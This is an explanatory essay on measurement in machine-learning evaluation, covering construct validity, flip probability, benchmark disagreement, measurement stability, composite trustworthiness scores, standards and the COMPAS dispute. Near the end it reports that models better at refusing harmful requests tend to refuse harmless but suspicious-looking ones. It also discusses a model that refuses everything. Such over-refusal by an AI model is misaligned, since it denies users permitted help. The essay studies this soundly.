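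Some diseases have no definitive test. Imaging, surgical reports and histology often give conflicting results for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. *The problem with the 'truth'* proposes labels that record the likelihood of the disease instead of a forced yes or no. These labels preserve the experts' uncertainty, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

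People who agree on what a comment says and who might read it can still disagree about whether it is toxic enough to remove. If 60 percent of raters call it toxic, that does not mean there is a 60 percent chance that it should be removed. A developer could follow the majority or give priority to the people the comment insults, but needs an argument beyond the percentage for either choice.

The percentage also depends on which raters the developer recruits. Suppose 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another consider a comment toxic. A panel with three raters from the first group for every one from the second would, on average, split 60 to 40 in favour of "toxic". With the opposite mix, the average split would be 60 to 40 against. A developer who reports agreement with human raters should therefore state who the raters were and give the score for each group separately.

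## How is a metric justified, and can several be combined into one trustworthiness score?

To justify a metric, developers have to show that it measures the property it is named after, which takes several kinds of evidence. They can average several metrics into one trustworthiness score, but which model ranks first may depend on the weights and scales they choose.

### Construct validity

Social scientists often measure properties that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call these properties constructs, and a score has construct validity to the extent that it measures the intended construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to machine learning. One example is software that selects patients in the United States for extra care. The patients with the greatest needs should benefit most, but many developers used the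 cost of care to measure need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. A model could therefore predict costs accurately and still select the wrong patients. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black.

A measure should also give similar results when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, treats random errors like this one as a failure of reliability and systematic errors as a failure of validity.

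Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Two are fairly loose: the scores should look plausible, and they should support interesting hypotheses about the construct. The other five are more demanding:

- Content validity means that the metric covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else.
- Convergent validity means that the scores correlate with other, already validated measures of the same construct.
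- Discriminant validity means that the scores correlate with measures of other constructs only as far as the constructs themselves are related.
- Predictive validity means that the scores predict related outcomes that did not go into them.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and evidence for one can mislead. Several programs that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending count arrests instead of crimes. Their scores would probably agree with one another, but only because the programs share this fault.

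### Does flip probability measure robustness?

Flip probability, the label-free count of changed predictions, does poorly on several of these tests. It covers small artificial changes to an image but not photographs from a new clinic. It also counts every changed answer as a fault. If model A labels a melanoma as a harmless mole and then switches to the correct answer as the picture brightens, its flip probability rises. The metric also gives the same weight to a switch from eczema to psoriasis as to a switch from melanoma to mole.

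Taori and colleagues' comparison of artificial and natural changes gives little reason to expect flip probability to agree closely with other measures of robustness. But the comparison did not include flip probability, so someone would have to repeat it with that measure to be sure.

Flip probability also doesn't distinguish a robust model from one that ignores its input, since a classifier that always outputs "eczema" gets a perfect score. The clinic could check whether this matters among realistic models by comparing each model's flip probability with how often it gives its most common diagnosis. If the models with the lowest flip probabilities are the ones that label nearly everything eczema, the metric is partly measuring how often a model repeats one diagnosis.

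It would be more useful to test whether flip probability predicts how much accuracy a model loses in use. Developers could compute flip probability for many models before clinics install them, then measure each model's loss of accuracy afterwards. They would need correct diagnoses, but only for a sample of patients at some of the clinics. If models with lower flip probability lost less accuracy, other clinics with similar patients and cameras would have a reason to use the metric without labels.

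The consequences of using the score depend on how much developers care about it. If they compete on it, they have an incentive to train models that ignore small input changes, including ones that matter, as Tramèr and colleagues' robust networks did.

Flip probability is a good measure of how stable predictions are under the changes tested, but calling it a measure of robustness requires evidence from outside the test.

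### How benchmark developers support their claims

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often developers of language model benchmarks provide such evidence. They began with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts selected and reviewed the final 445.

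Of these articles, 78.2 percent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of the definitions were contested. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4 percent of the articles, and 35.2 percent compared their benchmark with other benchmarks of similar properties. To compare results, 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Two experts reviewed each of 46 articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain the low rate of statistical testing.

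A benchmark can be valid for a narrow claim but not a broader one. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, was meant to test informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for grade-school maths. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests they had seen some of the originals in training. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of logical reasoning than of ability in grade-school maths.

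Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face. They propose a framework with four levels: a broad concept, a precise version of it, an instrument and the resulting measurements. For the clinic, the broad concept is robustness. A precise version might be that the diagnosis stays the same in any light in which a dermatologist could still make it. The instrument is the program that darkens photographs and counts changed diagnoses, and the measurements are 15 percent for A and 5 percent for B.

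In an earlier version of the argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observe that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. At the clinic, this would mean choosing a darkening program before deciding which lighting conditions matter. Dermatologists and patients can help decide which conditions matter without knowing how the program works, and Wallach and colleagues claim this wider participation as one benefit of their framework.

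### Benchmarks with the same name

If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank models in a similar order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, grouped by the property each was supposed to measure. They excluded eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or the answer format distorted them.

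Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge ranked models similarly, but the rankings were often as similar between benchmarks for different capabilities as between benchmarks for the same one. Benchmarks for the same safety property often ranked models differently. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, many correlations between rankings were near zero or negative.

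Some benchmarks correlated more strongly with another group of benchmarks than with their own. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that simply reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with the reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 stronger than its correlation with the other bias benchmarks.

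Benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by a language model, also tended to produce similar rankings. In a joint analysis, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared property did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A company that reports good results on three safety benchmarks graded by the same kind of judge may therefore have less independent evidence than it appears to have.

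These correlations do not show which benchmark is at fault. Two bias benchmarks may disagree because one is poor, or because they test different kinds of bias. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which may explain much of the agreement between capability benchmarks. They had no group for robustness benchmarks, so their results do not show whether those agree.

### Measurement stability

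Sometimes the trained model is itself the measuring instrument, for example when it estimates the severity of eczema from a photograph. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes that equally acceptable models should then give the same measurement. If m₁ and m₂ are any two such models, o is an observation and c is a context in which the quantity keeps its meaning, then

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c).

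She calls this measurement stability. A test of it keeps the observation the same and changes the model, for instance by retraining it or using different sensors, whereas a robustness test keeps one model and changes its input.

Standard tests can miss this kind of failure. Suppose two models rate eczema from 0 to 10. For a mild case with a true severity of 2, the first gives 2.5 and the second 1.5. For a severe case with a true severity of 8, the first gives 7.5 and the second 8.5. Both are wrong by half a point each time, so they have the same average error. But if a patient improves from 8 to 2, the first model shows an improvement of 5 points and the second shows 7. A drug trial could reach different conclusions depending on which model it used.

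Žliobaitė demonstrated the problem with two simple models that estimated temperature from different, partly overlapping sets of chemical sensors. She trained both on earlier readings and tested them on later ones. The models had similar average errors, calibration and sensitivity to random input noise, but the gap between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature.

This demonstration shows that the failure can occur but doesn't establish how common it is, because she chose the sensors for it and compared only two models on one dataset. The definition also leaves the tester to decide how close the measurements must be and which models count as equally acceptable. Two models that differ only in their random seed are a much easier case than two that use different sensors.

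The idea is useful for language models that act as judges. If two judges match human ratings equally often but rank the same ten chatbots differently for safety, the ranking depends on the choice of judge. Agreement between the judges would not prove either one right, because both may make the same errors.

### Five reliability metrics and 521 vision models

Even well-justified metrics may measure separate things. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, compared five reliability metrics on 234 existing models and 287 that they trained themselves. The models identified animals in wildlife photographs, land use in satellite images or breast cancer in tissue samples. Each metric gave a score from 0 to 1:

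| Property | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on data like the training data |
| Robustness to changed data | Average accuracy on three kinds of changed data, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Robustness to attack | Accuracy under deliberate attack, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Calibration | 1 − (average calibration error / 0.5) |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | How well the model's outputs separate familiar from unfamiliar images, where 0.5 is chance |

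For most pairs of metrics, one accounted for less than 20 percent of the variation in the other. The main exception was that, in all three tasks, models more robust to changed data also tended to be better calibrated. Ordinary accuracy had a weak negative relationship with robustness to attack.

The metrics seldom conflicted outright. The more common risk is that a developer improves one property without addressing the others. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence, generally improved calibration but did not improve the other scores. Only training on attacked images consistently improved resistance to attack, and it slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.

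Some methods improved several scores together. Combining the answers of several models, for example, improved every metric except the detection of unfamiliar inputs. This is compatible with the weak correlations, because Corso and colleagues subtracted the average score for each type of method before calculating the correlations. Subtracting it removed any benefit that a method brings to all its models, so the correlations describe only differences between models built in similar ways.

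CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, funded the study and published a summary for policymakers. In it, CSET warns against writing a single technical specification or test for reliability, because a system that adapts well to a new environment may still be easy to attack.

### Weights and scales

Suppose the clinic now measures robustness by accuracy on blurred photographs, a test on which A does better than B. A scores 0.90 for robustness and 0.60 for calibration, while B scores 0.70 and 0.75. The usual way to combine such scores is a weighted average,

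overall score = w × calibration + (1 − w) × robustness,

where w is the weight on calibration. Other rules are possible. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) treats reliability as generalisability multiplied by robustness, so a model that scores zero on either has no reliability at all. A cautious clinic might instead judge each model by its worst score.

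| Rule | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.750 | 0.725 | A |
| Average with double weight on calibration | 0.700 | 0.733 | B |
| Product | 0.540 | 0.525 | A |
| Worst score | 0.600 | 0.700 | B |

With a weighted average, A ranks first as long as calibration has less than about 57 percent of the weight. More test photographs would make the four scores more precise, but they would not help the clinic decide which weight is right.

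Even equal weights can favour one model, because the result also depends on how each score is scaled. Corso and colleagues divide the calibration error by 0.5, which they treat as the worst case. On that scale, the calibration scores of 0.60 for A and 0.75 for B correspond to errors of 0.20 and 0.125. If the clinic regarded an error of 0.25 as the worst case, those scores would fall to 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B. The equally weighted averages would then be 0.55 for A and 0.60 for B, so B would lead although neither model had changed.

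An average can also give a useless model a high score. Take a classifier that always answers "no tumour" with 50 percent confidence, on a task where half the images show a tumour. Its accuracy is 0.5 on every version of the data, so both of Corso and colleagues' robustness ratios are 1. It is perfectly calibrated, which gives another 1, and it detects unfamiliar images at the chance rate of 0.5. Its overall score with equal weights is

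(0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.80.

A useful model with scores of 0.95 for accuracy, 0.90 for robustness to changed data, 0.30 for robustness to attack, 0.90 for calibration and 0.70 for detection would average only 0.75. Multiplying the scores still ranks the constant classifier higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.16 for the useful model. A minimum requirement for accuracy would exclude the constant classifier, but checking accuracy requires labels. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that a single score loses detail and that the weights should depend on the application.

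### Composite benchmarks and profiles

Composite benchmarks for language models have the same difficulty, with more properties to combine. TrustLLM, released in 2024, covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Adding these into one total would require deciding how much privacy makes up for a given loss of truthfulness.

The parts of a composite score do not have to correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up ratings of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. A trustworthiness score could be built the same way, so weak correlations alone would not rule it out. But its developers would have to justify their choice of parts and weights, because they could not argue that all the parts measure one underlying property.

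Anyone combining metrics into one score would also have to check each metric. DecodingTrust, another composite benchmark, includes a fairness test in which models predict from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how much the predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues found that this score was more closely related to knowledge than to other measures of bias, and that models with higher knowledge scores did worse on it. They suggest that such models may have learned more about how income really differs between groups. A combined score that included this test could therefore penalise a model for its knowledge while appearing to penalise it for unfairness.

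Averaging two scores is especially misleading when models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that look suspicious. A model that refuses everything scores 1 for refusing harmful requests and 0 for answering harmless ones, and a model that refuses nothing scores the reverse. Both average 0.5, although they would fail their users in different ways.

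A profile instead reports each score separately, with its uncertainty. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite property separately, though they accept that combining several measures can help when no single one is adequate. With a profile, a clinic that requires at least 0.65 on both robustness and calibration can see that only B qualifies. The clinic should set that minimum before it sees the results, or it could choose one that favours the model it already prefers.

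If both models pass, a clinic with a profile of their scores still has to choose between A's robustness and B's calibration. It could compare their likely consequences in a common unit, such as the number of melanomas missed per 1,000 patients. This would give the weights a clear meaning, but estimating that number requires knowing the correct diagnoses. Without them, the clinic can at least report the range of weights for which each model has the higher combined score. If one model is better on every score, it has the higher combined score under any set of positive weights.

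### Standards and legal requirements

Official bodies mostly regulate how developers assess these properties, not which score is good enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, treats trustworthiness as a set of characteristics to balance in context, including reliability, safety and fairness. CSET notes that the framework defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", but doesn't specify which circumstances matter or what performing as required means.

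The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess robustness. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. As with the certified radius, the answer these proofs guarantee may be wrong.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical threshold. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write more detailed technical standards. If a provider follows a standard the EU has formally cited for this purpose, the law presumes that its system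 meets the requirements the standard covers.

A standard can make results comparable by fixing the perturbations, the sample size and the formula. Two laboratories that follow it should report nearly the same score for the same model. But agreement on how to calculate a score does not settle what the correct answers are, or whether the score measures the right thing.

The dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, illustrates the difference. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another reoffend. In both groups, a program labels 80 percent of those who reoffend and 20 percent of those who do not as high risk, so its error rates are equal. However, 40 of the 50 people labelled high risk in the first group reoffend (80 percent), compared with 16 of 32 in the second (50 percent).

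Critics of COMPAS objected that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk label meant the same probability of reoffending for both. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a program that makes mistakes generally cannot satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, so rechecking the calculations could not have settled the dispute.
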